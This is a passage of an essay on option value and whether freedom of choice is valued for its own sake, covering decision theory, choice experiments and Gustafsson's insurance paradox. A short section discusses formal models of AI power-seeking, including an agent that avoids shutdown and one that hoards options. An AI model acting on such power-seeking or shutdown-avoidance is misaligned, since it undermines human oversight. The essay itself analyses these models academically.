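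The second diner pays for chicken to be on the menu but never orders it, so she breaks the first axiom. Ahn and Sarver write that such behaviour suggests "a pure preference for freedom of choice". It is better evidence of terminal value than any booking, but there are other explanations. She may wrongly expect to want chicken. Or the record may be too short, because someone with a one-in-ten chance of ordering chicken each night has about a 35% chance of not ordering it in ten visits. We could show her a long record of her orders and see whether she still pays. If she does, and agrees that she will never want chicken, a mistaken forecast no longer explains why she pays.

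The test can also miss terminal value in an option the diner sometimes uses. Suppose she wants chicken one night in ten and gains 0.5 from it on those nights, which makes the option worth 0.05 to her. If she gets another 0.05 from simply having a choice, she will pay 0.1. Using Ahn and Sarver's method, we would attribute the whole 0.1 to the chicken and infer that she gains 1 on those nights. Her orders would be the same in either case. The first axiom detects terminal value only when the option is never chosen.

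Dean and McNeill (2014) tested Ahn and Sarver's model in an experiment, which they reported under the same title, *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*. Subjects ranked menus of work contracts and later chose how much effort to put in under those contracts. Dean and McNeill found that 48% of subjects strictly preferred flexibility, and that subjects who would pay to include an option were more likely to use it. We would expect this if subjects were uncertain about their future tastes, but it doesn't rule out that they also place some terminal value on flexibility. Detecting terminal value requires an experiment that removes the instrumental value.

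### Power as an average over goals

A measure of power from AI research has the same form as Kreps's formula. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They want to measure how well a state places the agent to achieve a range of goals, so they average over many reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

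V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from state s if its reward function is R. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for s itself, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Each V* is a maximum over the agent's possible policies, and the measure averages these maxima over reward functions. In Kreps's terms, the state is the menu, the policies available from it are the dishes, and the reward functions are the taste states. Suppose the reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of ½, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of ⅔, the average of the better of two draws.

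Kreps's diner is unsure about her own future tastes, but the agent in Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is certain that its utilities won't change. The random utility functions represent an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals. Suppose an agent knows that its reward is 0.9 for staying where it is and 0.2 for moving next door. Locking the door reduces its power from ⅔ to ½ but doesn't reduce its reward, because it would have stayed anyway.

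In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection to predicting behaviour from such averages. In his example, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Many rearrangements of these values would lead it to avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, so it shuts itself down.

So it is misleading to call power instrumentally valuable without saying for whom. Power is valuable by definition when averaged over the reward functions in the measure, because the measure is an average of what the best policy achieves. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's related complaint that some definitions of power make its instrumental value a tautology, and replies that even elementary results can be informative. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more besides, an agent with randomly drawn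 goals is more likely to choose it, and may accept some risk to reach it. That seems right as a prediction about an agent whose goals we don't know. For a particular agent, the extra lotteries have instrumental value only if they help with its own goal.

A state's power also depends on which reward functions are averaged. Turner and colleagues note that if the only reward function rewards being at a dead end, that dead end has the greatest possible power. They therefore compare states across many distributions of rewards, and prove that states with more options have at least as much power for most of them.

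Suppose we build an agent to maximise this measure itself, with a fixed distribution of reward functions. It would use resources to keep the door unlocked even if it had no use for the room next door. It would rank positions the same way as an agent that expects to draw one of those reward functions later and act on it, which is the identification problem again. If the second agent draws a reward function that favours being in the room next door, it will go there and stay, whereas the first agent never draws a goal and so keeps its options open for as long as it can.

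### When a smaller menu is better

All of this assumes that extra options never make a menu worse. Dekel and colleagues drop that assumption in much of their analysis, because someone may want to limit her later choices. In their example, she expects that a sweet or salty snack might tempt her. Suppose a healthy snack is worth 10 to her today and either unhealthy snack is worth 0. There is a 20% chance that she will crave something sweet and a 20% chance that she will crave something salty, and she will satisfy either craving if she can. By today's standards, adding one unhealthy snack to the healthy one reduces the menu's value from 10 to 8, and adding both reduces it to 6.

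As with Ulysses, the extra options have negative instrumental value because they change what she will eat. An option can also do harm even if she never takes it. Ahn and Sarver mention a model by Gul and Pesendorfer in which resisting temptation itself lowers utility, so the dieter may eat the healthy snack every time and still wish the cake weren't there.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, study another cost of options that go unused. A physician receives a diagnostic report, chooses a treatment, and later faces criticism if a different treatment would have been better. There are two equally likely types of patient:

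| Treatment | Value for type 1 | Value for type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

After a favourable report, the chance that the patient is type 1 is 60%, and after an unfavourable one it is 40%. The two reports are equally likely. If only the established and standard treatments are available, she chooses the established one after a favourable report and the standard one after an unfavourable one, and her average is 6. If the experimental treatment is also available, she uses it after a favourable report, and her average rises to 6.5.

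With hindsight, the best treatments on the shorter menu would have averaged 8 (10 for type 1 and 6 for type 2), 2 more than the 6 she achieved. On the longer menu, they would have averaged 10, 3.5 more than her 6.5. If criticism lowers her payoff by K for each unit she falls short, the shorter menu is worth 6 − 2K to her and the longer one is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. She prefers the shorter menu if K is greater than ⅓, even though the longer one is better for her patients.

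Criticism doesn't affect which treatment she chooses from a given menu, because the hindsight standard is the same whatever she picks. So we can infer from her treatment choices what she learns from reports, but not how much she minds criticism. Her ranking of menus alone doesn't fully separate the two either. Cheung and Wang prove that her treatment choices and menu ranking together determine both. Ahn and Sarver combine the same two kinds of evidence for the diner.

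The physician's dislike of the longer menu is instrumental if she minds only the criticism. She would not object to having the experimental treatment on the menu if nobody could blame her for not using it. Cheung and Wang also allow K to represent private regret. An unused option can then hurt her even if nobody else knows about it, but it does so by causing an unpleasant feeling.

### What happens to the diner's goal in a new model

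Copying the diner's utilities to a new model of restaurants by trace works if the traces record both her taste on the night and what she ate. In the version where she has a 90% chance of wanting steak and gets 1 for eating what she wants, "wanted chicken, ate chicken" is worth 1 in both models and "wanted chicken, ate steak" is worth 0. She can work out the value of any menu from these utilities and the new model's probabilities, so she loses nothing.

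If the traces record only the dish, "ate steak" could mean that she got what she wanted or that she didn't. Like the vending-machine customer who likes to choose, she then has two old utilities for the same trace. Averaging them doesn't help, because the average depends on where she used to eat. If she used to eat at restaurants that served only one dish, steak was worth 0.9 on average and chicken 0.1. If she used to eat at restaurants that served both, she always ordered what she wanted, so each dish was worth 1 every time she had it.

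In either case each dish now has a single utility, so she again ranks menus by their best dish. She will no longer pay anything to have chicken as well as steak. With the second set of averages, she will also accept a chicken-only restaurant as readily as any other, although by her old standards it was worth 0.1.

So a translation can destroy an option value that was purely instrumental. The coffee drinker could recalculate his option value from the new model because the translation preserved his utilities. The diner can't, because each meal's utility depended partly on what she wanted that night. She could prevent the loss by adding her taste to the trace, without having to record which other dishes were on the menu.

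## People who pay to choose between equally good options

The diner who pays to have chicken on the menu but never orders it may think she will want it one day, so it is hard to tell why she pays. An experimenter can rule out that explanation by offering a choice between two options that the subject finds equally good. Choosing between them herself can't get her a better result, so if she still pays to choose, she must be paying for something else.

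### Finding two equally good lotteries

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, ran this experiment online with 1,422 participants. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries, which paid in points worth a little money:

- Lottery A: a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600
- Lottery B: a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of X

Lottery A stayed the same, while X varied between 1,890 and 2,840. Someone who prefers A when X is 2,280 and B when X is 2,300 must be roughly indifferent when X is 2,290. Lottery A pays 1,350 points on average, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would be indifferent at X = 2,100. A more cautious person would need a higher X to be indifferent, because B is riskier.

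A program picked each new X to make the next answer as informative as possible. It sometimes went back to values that should have been easy for the participant, to check whether she would contradict herself, and scored her consistency. Freundt and colleagues excluded another 370 people who took A even at the highest X they saw, or B even at the lowest, because their answers didn't show at which X they were indifferent between the two.

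### The price of choosing

In the second step, each participant saw lottery A next to the version of B that she had found equally good. She could choose between them herself or leave the choice to an anonymous participant, whose pay was the same either way. She made this decision ten times, at prices between −600 and 600 points. A negative price meant that she received points for choosing herself.

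If U is the value she places on either lottery, p is the price and d is whatever she gains from choosing in itself, then:

- Choosing herself is worth U + d − p
- Delegating is worth U

She should therefore choose whenever p is less than d. If a participant cares only about the lotteries, d is zero, so she should accept any bonus for choosing and refuse to pay to choose.

Freundt and colleagues found that participants would pay an average of 67 points to choose, or 5.0% of lottery A's expected value. The 53.8% with a positive d would pay an average of 184 points to choose, but the 27.1% with a negative d would pay an average of 119 to have someone else choose. The other 19.1% had a d of zero.

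About half of these participants valued choosing and more than a quarter preferred not to choose, so it would be misleading to say that people in general value it. The median was only 12 points, so the people willing to pay a lot account for much of the average. The sums were also tiny, since 67 points were worth less than seven pence. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 students in a Swiss laboratory, where points were worth more, the average was 43 points and the median was zero.

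### How much instrumental value was left

The ten choices can't locate a participant's point of indifference exactly. If she slightly preferred one of the lotteries, choosing would have some instrumental value for her, and she might pay for that.

This can't explain much of what the most consistent participants, 49% of the sample, paid. On a cautious estimate, X was off by about 13 points on average for them. Since B pays X only half the time, that error changes B's average payoff by 6.5 points. A participant who cared about average payoffs would therefore lose at most 6.5 points by delegating, even if the other person always picked the worse lottery. The most consistent participants would pay 76 points. Freundt and colleagues, who also allowed for attitudes to risk, put the remaining instrumental benefit for this group at less than 1% of the value of the lotteries. The benefit was substantial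 only for the least consistent participants, who were 4.3% of the sample.

When participants kept the choice, 49.3% of 743 took A and 50.7% took B. This is weak evidence that each person was indifferent between them, because people with clear favourites could also divide evenly. A more helpful finding is that participants who said they trusted others less were no more willing to pay. We would expect them to pay more if people were paying to avoid a bad choice by a stranger.

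Freundt and colleagues point out that there was no time limit, so a participant who was undecided could think for as long as she liked before deciding whether to delegate. She didn't need to keep the choice to get more time, which makes it less likely that she was keeping it, like Kreps's diner, in case her tastes changed.

All this makes it unlikely that most participants were paying for a better lottery, but it doesn't establish that they valued choosing terminally. Economists here call the value of choosing intrinsic if it remains when the lotteries are equally good, so it can still come from how choosing makes people feel. Freundt and colleagues suggest that keeping a decision may make people feel competent, or spare them the discomfort of having someone else decide for them. A participant who pays for either reason is treating the choice as a means, like the woman who keeps a return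 ticket so that she can sleep. The experiment removes money as a motive, but it doesn't give participants another way to get these feelings, as a sleeping pill would give the woman another way to sleep.

The measurements also can't show whether people like choosing or dislike delegating. Either would make d positive, because d is only the difference between the value they place on choosing and the value they place on delegating.

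### A coin instead of a person

In another experiment with 195 participants, Freundt and colleagues replaced the anonymous participant with a fair coin. The average payment fell from 67 points to 33. This was still significantly above zero, but the 97 most consistent participants paid an average of 15 points, which was not.

People might pay to avoid the coin because they dislike leaving things to chance. An expected-utility agent who cares only about money has no reason to do this, since a toss between two lotteries each worth U to her is also worth U. So either someone who pays doesn't maximise expected utility, or we have to include how the lottery was selected in the outcome. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether people who pay to choose like choosing or dislike randomness, and that people who pay to delegate may like randomness.

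People paid twice as much to choose for themselves when the alternative was another person's choice rather than a coin flip. Some participants probably minded another person deciding for them. A dislike of randomness doesn't easily explain the difference. The other person's choice was less predictable than a coin flip, but this shouldn't matter to someone who finds both lotteries equally good.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) reached a different conclusion about motives in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*. They tested whether people wanted power, self-reliance or independence from others. Subjects in both France and Japan placed a significant value on holding control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive in either country. Someone who wants to rely on herself should also dislike relying on a coin, so self-reliance could account for the 33 points that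 people paid to avoid the coin, but it doesn't obviously account for the rest. The two experiments used different tasks, and people's motives may differ between them.

### Keeping control of a project

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a larger premium in a more complicated task. A "principal" could run a project herself or hand it to an "agent". Whoever ran it chose between two versions, one better for the principal and the other usually better for the agent, and decided how much effort to put in. Each unit of effort was costly and raised the chance of success by one percentage point.

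In one of the ten games, success paid the principal 220 points if she ran her preferred version and 190 if the agent ran his. Failure paid 100. An effort of E cost E²/100 points, so the best effort for a principal who cared only about her average payoff was 60, at a cost of 36. The principal had to state the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the project. For her, that should have been 40:

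- Keep the project, with an effort of 60: 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136
- Hand it over, with an effort of 40: 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136

Suppose a principal demands an effort of 50 instead. She is then indifferent between keeping control of a project worth 136 points on average and handing over control of one worth 0.5 × 190 + 0.5 × 100 = 145 points. Being in control therefore seems to be worth 9 points to her.

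But she might have demanded more effort because she dislikes risk or cares what the agent earns. To account for these motives, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's decisions into two lotteries. The control lottery had the payoffs she would face if she kept the project, and the delegation lottery had those she would face if the agent put in exactly the effort she demanded. Both also paid a second person what the agent would have earned. Later in the session, without being told that the lotteries came from her own decisions, the principal stated each lottery's certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place.

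During the game, the principal had in effect declared keeping control and delegating equally good. If she later puts a higher price on the delegation lottery than on the control lottery, the difference must be the value she placed on being in control. On average, the 69 principals valued their delegation lotteries 16.7% more than their control lotteries. The difference was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%.

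The size of this premium depends on how one measures it. When Bartling and colleagues compared the lotteries' average payoffs instead of their certainty equivalents, the premium was 7.1%. It was positive in all ten games on both measures, so the finding that it is positive is more reliable than any estimate of its size.

Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the premium, which we wouldn't expect if principals were paying for a small, fixed pleasure in taking part. The premium was also larger when the principal's and agent's interests were more closely aligned. It should have been smaller in that case if principals had been guarding against an agent who might act against their interests.

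However, a principal who kept the project chose the version, did the work, affected what the agent earned and avoided being in a subordinate position. We can't tell from the experiment which of these she paid for. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, participants chose only for themselves and had no work to do, which may partly explain why they paid less.

Bartling and colleagues also tested whether people will pay simply to be the one who acts. They offered subjects the chance to roll the dice that determined their winnings, instead of letting the experimenter do it. But 91% of the principals would pay nothing for this. Most people who value control apparently want to decide something, and they can't decide how dice land.

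### People who prefer fewer decisions

Other experiments have found that people would rather avoid a choice. Grüner and Rohde (2022), in *The Value of Choice*, asked 3,984 members of a German survey panel to pick one of several lotteries. In the main version there were three, each with two equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Lower prize | Higher prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | €9 | €11 |
| B | €7 | €14 |
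| C | €5 | €17 |

Some participants chose directly from the full list of lotteries. Others first chose between one lottery and the rest as a group, and those who took the group then chose from it. Both procedures offered the same lotteries, so someone who cared only about the prizes should have picked the same one either way.

More participants took the lottery that stood on its own (38%) than took the lottery in the same position when it was first on a full list (24%). Grüner and Rohde fitted a model of attitudes to risk and choice to these answers. They estimated that making a second decision had a negative value on average, although the value was positive for about 41% of participants.

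Careless answers could explain some of this. A participant who clicked at random would choose each of three listed lotteries a third of the time, but would choose a lottery offered on its own half the time. Grüner and Rohde therefore also checked the results without roughly the fastest quarter of participants. The gap hardly changed, at 36% against 23%.

This result conflicts less with Freundt and colleagues' than it seems. The German participants chose for themselves, whichever procedure they followed. A participant who took the lottery on its own had still chosen it while the others were available. She avoided a second decision, which people can dislike even if they want to make the choice themselves.

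A 2020 experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux is harder to reconcile with a taste for options. As Grüner and Rohde describe it, subjects stated how much they would pay for menus of subscriptions to media websites. The menus varied in size, and subjects knew they might have to buy one at a random price and then choose a subscription from it. On average, they valued a menu less than its best item, which violates Kreps's second condition, that extra items never make a menu worse.

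Le Lec and Tarroux suggest that subjects may have feared choosing badly from a longer menu, or may have used a rough shortcut to value it. Both explanations are compatible with a positive terminal value for having options, because the experiment measured only the total value of the longer menu, which was negative. If someone values a longer menu at 3 in itself but expects the added effort and mistakes to be worth −5 to her, she will pay up to 2 to avoid it.

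### Judging menus for other people

In *Freedom counts* (2025), Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about menus intended for someone else. Two identical men, Mr. Green and Mr. Yellow, each needed a minor operation and four days of recovery in hospital. Their insurance plans covered different hospitals, each with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. The medical care was equally good everywhere.

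For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan was better overall. A case was relevant if a participant thought that one plan offered more freedom but that its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. If she still judged the freer plan better overall, the researchers counted her as valuing freedom for itself.

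Participants chose the freer plan in 48% of relevant cases, and 85% of those with at least one relevant case chose it at least once. The rate was 56% when the plans' best hospitals were equally good and 27% when the freer plan's best hospital was worse.

Some comparisons added a hospital that nobody should want. In the table, the first rating is for staff and the second for comfort. The last column covers participants who thought that the longer plan gave more freedom and that the best hospitals were equally good.

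| Hospitals in both plans | Extra hospital in the longer plan | Judged the longer plan better |
|---|---|---|
| 70/90 and 71/89 | 68/88 | 59% |
| 70/90 and 71/89 | 60/60 | 53% |
| 70/90 and 71/89 | 20/30 | 49% |
| 80/75 and 95/95 | 71/89 | 33% |

Uncertainty about the men's tastes can't explain these answers, because each extra hospital is worse on both ratings than one already in the plan. But the percentages leave out people who didn't think the extra hospital added freedom. Among all participants, 25% thought adding the 20/30 hospital improved the plan and 28% thought it made the plan worse.

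Participants may also have instrumental reasons for wanting the extra hospital. Ferreira and colleagues consider whether participants imagined it might be closer to home, but say this is an unlikely reason to want a hospital rated 20/30. A more serious possibility is that participants thought the better hospitals might be full. A bad hospital would then be better than none, so they would be right to prefer the longer plan even if they placed no value on freedom.

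The survey also asked about freedom before asking which plan was better overall, which may have prompted people to consider it in their overall judgment. Respondents also didn't have to pay for the options, and people may approve of options for others that they wouldn't buy for themselves, so these answers don't contradict Le Lec and Tarroux's finding.

### Who chose and what was available

Two different things could be valuable in these experiments. One is having made the choice oneself, and the other is having had alternatives. The experiments vary them differently:

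| Experiment | Who chooses | What is on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Freundt and colleagues | The participant, or else a stranger or a coin | The same two lotteries |
| Bartling and colleagues | The principal or the agent | The same two versions of a project |
| Grüner and Rohde | The participant | The same lotteries, in one step or two |
| Le Lec and Tarroux | The participant | Menus of different sizes |
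| Ferreira and colleagues | The patient | Plans with different hospitals |

The hospital survey comes closest to isolating the value of having alternatives. In the comparisons with an unwanted third hospital, the patient chooses for himself from at least two hospitals under either plan. Anyone who values only the patient's choosing for himself therefore has no reason to prefer the plan with more hospitals.

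Freundt and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the value of having chosen, but it doesn't fully separate that from the value of having options. The lotteries are the same whoever decides, but the participant can pick between them only if she keeps the choice. If she delegates, she gives up both having the options and making the choice, so a participant who pays 67 points may be paying for either.

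### Copying the value of having chosen

Suppose a participant values points at face value and gets the equivalent of 67 extra points from choosing for herself. If lottery B pays 600, the result is worth 667 to her if she selected B, before subtracting any price she paid to choose, and 600 if a stranger selected it. A trace that records only "B, 600 points" can therefore have either utility, like the trace coin–tea for the vending-machine customer who likes to choose.

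Recording who made the selection fixes this. "I selected B, 600 points" and "a stranger selected B, 600 points" are then different traces, and copying their utilities preserves the participant's willingness to pay up to 67 points to choose. She might have imagined that the stranger would choose after her, but Freundt and colleagues had collected the strangers' choices in advance. If she learns this and translates her goal, she will still pay up to 67 points, which is right if she cares only about who chose.

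The label may need to record more of what happened than "I chose" or "I didn't". If she minds a stranger choosing for her more than a coin flip, the trace has to record whether the stranger or the coin selected the lottery. The same remedy works for people who pay to delegate, and for someone who dislikes making a second decision, if the trace records each decision she makes.

Suppose the participant learns that the computer would have played B whichever button she pressed. The trace "I pressed the button for B, B was played, 600 points" is possible in both her old model and her new one. Trace-level translation therefore copies its value of 667 into the new model, and she will still pay up to 67 points to press the button. That is correct if she likes pressing buttons, but not if she wanted to determine which lottery she got, because the button doesn't affect that.

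The dice result suggests that most people would be in the second position, since 91% of the principals wouldn't pay to perform an action through which they decided nothing. For them, "I chose" is accurate only if pressing the other button would have led to the other lottery, which depends on the model's branching structure. So a trace that records who chose preserves the value of having chosen only if "chose" means the same thing in the new model as in the old one.

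### Copying the value of having had alternatives

Recording who chose doesn't help at all in the hospital case. Suppose an official buys insurance for a patient who always goes to hospital A. The official pays extra for a plan that also covers hospital B, which is worse, so that the patient has an alternative.

If she learns that B was never part of the plan, she is like the customer who thought a committed vending machine was open. In both models the trace is "the patient chose A, stayed four days, went home", and the patient made the choice. Trace-level translation therefore copies the old utility, and the official keeps paying extra.

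To prevent this, the trace has to record both that the patient went to A and that B was available. The official can't tell from the patient's movements whether B was available, since he would have gone to A either way. She could add the insurer's brochure to the trace, because receiving a brochure is a visible event. But if the brochure lists B by mistake, she will keep paying for a hospital the patient could never have used.

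## Whether a larger set of options is better in itself

The official who pays for a second hospital wants the patient to have an alternative he will never use, but wanting this doesn't make her right to want it. Philosophers disagree about whether having more options is good in itself or good only for what it leads to.

In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) argues that freedom of choice is good only for what it leads to. In his example, someone can buy insurance or skip it. Buying costs money now and skipping leaves her at risk later, so a rational person could prefer either. Suppose she would buy. If freedom of choice has terminal value, she should be better off with the menu {buy, skip} than with {buy}, where insurance is compulsory, even though she ends up with the same policy at the same price. The paradox appears when we add a third option, getting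 the insurance free.

### Reasons to think that freedom is an end

Economists usually value a menu by its best item. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, illustrates this with the budget set, which contains every bundle of goods a consumer can afford. If every bundle disappeared except the one she would have bought anyway, she would be as well off as before, according to standard theory. Sen calls this a "no-nonsense instrumental view" and points out that it makes sense only if having choices has no value in itself. Showing that freedom is useful doesn't settle whether it also has value in itself, because something can be both a means and an end. Sen contrasts Milton Friedman, who defended freedom mainly for how productive it is, with Karl Marx, who in Sen's view ultimately defended it for its own sake.

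The budget set example illustrates what the standard view implies, but it isn't an argument against that view, because someone who thinks the consumer has lost nothing can accept the implication.

The philosopher Ian Carter notes that people ask how much freedom someone has, not only whether she is free to do a particular thing. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021), he argues that we care about the amount because freedom is valuable "as such". The freedom to buy insurance, for example, has what Carter calls specific value, which it gets from the value of insurance. It also has non-specific value, simply because it is some freedom. He concludes that a measure of freedom has to ignore how good the options are, because otherwise it would measure their value instead.

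Non-specific value need not be terminal. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) uses Carter's work to distinguish several ways freedom can be valuable. A woman who doesn't smoke may still benefit from being free to, because she can't foresee what she will care about. After a very stressful year, cigarettes might be her only comfort. Any freedom could be useful in this way, whatever it is a freedom to do, but its value would still be instrumental. She is like Kreps's diner, except that she can't list the tastes she might acquire. Freedom may also have what Boccacci calls constitutive value, as part of something else that people value in itself, such as the status of a free citizen. Carter's intrinsic version is the separate claim that freedom is worth having as an end.

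People who rise up against their oppressors often have no particular action in mind that they want to take once free. This example, which Carter takes from Isaiah Berlin, is good evidence that they value freedom non-specifically. It is weaker evidence that they value it terminally, since they may expect to find uses for it later.

Thomas Hurka's example isolates terminal value better. One menu has two options, and another has the same two plus eight more. Your favourite is on both, so you will end up with the same thing either way, yet the longer menu may still seem better. As Gustafsson explains, Hurka thinks agency is an ideal, which people realise by having an effect on the world and determining facts about it. Someone who picks one option out of ten is able "to say no nine times", in Hurka's words. She is responsible for turning down those nine, whether or not they were any good, so she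 determines more facts than someone who has only one option.

### Why three conditions lead to counting

If a measure of freedom has to ignore how good the options are, it could simply count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, prove that three plausible conditions leave no alternative. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, states them in roughly this form:

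1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom. Compulsory insurance at full price offers as much as compulsory insurance for free.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. If two menus both gain the same new option, or both lose an option they shared, their ranking stays the same.

The proof also assumes that the ranking is transitive. {buy} and {free} rank equally by condition 1. Condition 3 lets us add skip to both, so {buy, skip} and {free, skip} also rank equally. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same size rank equally. {buy, free} ranks above {free} by condition 2, and adding skip to both preserves the order, so {buy, skip, free} ranks above {free, skip}. An extra option therefore always improves a menu, and the ranking must follow the number of options.

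Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". Foster finds that the result depends mostly on condition 1. If we weaken condition 2 to say only that a second option never reduces freedom, the only alternative to counting is that all menus offer equal freedom. If we also limit condition 3 to adding options, we get rules that count options up to some number and ignore any beyond it. None of these rules depends on what the options are.

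Counting options leads to some odd comparisons. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare a person who has ten ways of walking to work with one who can either walk or cycle. The first has five times as many options, but the second arguably has more choice.

### An instrumental reading of counting

Uncertain tastes can produce the same ranking of menus as counting their options, as Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's three-item menus showed. This holds even though counting seems to be the clearest case of valuing options terminally, since a person who counts ignores what the options are good for. In the simplest version, there is one taste state for each option, and in that state the option is worth 1 to the buyer and everything else is worth 0. A menu then gets 1 for each state whose favourite is on it, so Kreps's sum equals the number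 of options. The menu {buy, skip}, for example, gets 1 in the state where she wants to buy, 1 where she wants to skip and 0 where only free insurance will do, for a total of 2.

Foster describes another set of tastes that also ranks menus by the number of options they contain. Every possible order of preference is equally likely, and an option's utility is the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. When there are three options in all, the best item is worth 2 on average on a one-item menu, 2⅔ on a two-item menu and 3 on the full menu. The second added option raises the average by less than the first, but this doesn't change the ranking.

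So the identification problem arises even for someone who ranks menus purely by their length. But the tastes that explain her ranking are strange, because in half of Foster's equally likely orders she would rather pay for insurance than get it free. This is why Foster says that counting involves "unrealistic assumptions". Uncertainty about her tastes doesn't explain why a buyer would give something up to have the option of paying for something she could get free, if she is certain she will never want to use that option.

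### The insurance paradox

Many people would say that an option much like one already on the menu, but worse, adds nothing worth having. Sen's example is a second car much like the first but with a defective gearbox. Gustafsson agrees, and includes this judgment among five conditions that he thinks must hold if freedom of choice has terminal value. Let F be the terminal value of the freedom a menu offers, leaving aside how good its options are.

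1. **Diversity.** If a rational person could prefer either of two options, having both offers better freedom than having only one. So F(buy, skip) > F(buy).
2. **Dominated options.** Extra options don't improve the freedom if every rational person would prefer some option already on the menu to all of them. So F(buy, skip, free) is no greater than F(free).
3. **Expansion.** Adding options never makes the freedom worse. So F(buy, skip, free) is at least as great as F(free), and at least as great as F(buy, skip).
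4. **No choice.** A menu with one option never offers better freedom than another menu with one option, because neither offers any choice. So F(free) = F(buy).
5. **Transitivity.** If A offers at least as good freedom as B, and B at least as good as C, then A offers at least as good freedom as C.

Each condition is plausible, but they contradict one another:

- By conditions 2 and 3, F(free) = F(buy, skip, free).
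- By condition 3, F(buy, skip, free) ≥ F(buy, skip).
- By condition 1, F(buy, skip) > F(buy).
- By condition 5, it follows that F(free) > F(buy).
- By condition 4, F(free) = F(buy).

The first four steps imply that someone who must take free insurance has better freedom of choice than someone who must buy it. The first person is better off, but neither has a choice.

The argument needs only two options that rational people could rank differently and a third that they would all prefer to both. Such cases aren't rare. Gustafsson borrows another from the economist Robert Sugden, in which the options are a painful dental operation, one with side effects, and one with neither drawback.

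Gustafsson's solution is to reject condition 1. It is the only condition that implies that any menu offers better freedom than another, so without it F can be zero for every menu, meaning that freedom of choice has no terminal value.

Sugden objected that this style of argument would prove too much. Kenneth Arrow showed that several attractive conditions on collective decisions are inconsistent, and nobody concludes from this that democracy has no terminal value. Gustafsson replies that democracy may well be valuable only as a means, and that there is little reason to accept one of Arrow's conditions. The second point seems more important, because an inconsistency shows only that at least one condition is false. The conclusion therefore depends on which condition is hardest to give up.

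### Four ways out

For an expected-utility agent, the fifth condition isn't negotiable. If the terminal value of a menu is part of its utility, it is a number, and "at least as great as" is transitive for numbers. But the agent can give up any one of the others. Each row of this table is a way of scoring menus that breaks exactly one condition:

| Score | {buy} | {free} | {buy, skip} | {buy, skip, free} | Breaks |
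|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every menu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Diversity |
| Number of options | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Dominated options |
| Number of options a rational person might choose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Expansion |
| Average rank of the best option | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | No choice |

For the last row, suppose there are two rational orders of preference. Both put free insurance first, but one puts buying second and the other puts skipping second. First place scores 3, second place 2 and third place 1. If buying is the only option, it ranks second in one order and third in the other, for an average score of 1.5.

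The first row is Gustafsson's own view, and the others correspond to replies that he considers.

### Whether bad options can add freedom

Hurka would give up the condition on dominated options, since turning down a bad option is also an exercise of agency. Gustafsson answers with the example of an employee whose employer lets her switch to any lower salary whenever she likes, without pressuring her to do so. She now has many more options to refuse. If Hurka is right, her situation has improved in itself, which seems absurd.

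Hurka might say that only options concerning important goals count, meaning goals that shape days or years of a person's life. A large pay cut would certainly have that much effect, so this reply doesn't help him with the example of the employee.

Gustafsson also has a more general argument. Suppose the buyer can choose among three free policies that differ only in ways no rational person could care about. He claims that this choice offers no better freedom than one free policy. Now suppose two of the three are replaced with worse options, paying for insurance and going without. The number of options is the same and none is more attractive than before, so the freedom can't have improved. The menu {buy, skip, free} therefore offers no better freedom than {free}.

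This argument is unlikely to persuade Hurka. If refusing options has value, someone with three equally good policies gets to refuse two of them, so he could reject the argument's first step. The employee example is a better objection because it makes the drawback of his view easy to see. Not everyone finds that drawback unacceptable, judging by the people in the hospital survey who thought that including a clearly worse hospital improved a plan.

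One can also avoid the condition by agreeing with Hume that rationality never requires anyone to prefer one thing to another. No option would then be dominated in Gustafsson's sense. But Gustafsson points out that it would then be hard to explain why the car with the defective gearbox adds nothing valuable.

### Whether a good option can reduce freedom

The third row counts only options that a rational person might choose. The buyer has a real decision between buying and skipping. Once free insurance is available, the decision is trivial, and her score falls from 2 to 1.

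Gustafsson tests this by making the free policy only slightly better than its rivals. Suppose buying is worth 10 and skipping 0 in one rational order of preference, and the reverse in the other. The free policy is worth 10.01 in both. If the freedom to make a real decision is worth 2, choosing between buying and skipping is worth 12. Adding the free policy leaves no real decision to make, because it is the best option in both orders, so the total falls to 10.01. Gustafsson thinks it would be strange, at least for a liberal, to say that people are worse off because they have gained another good option.

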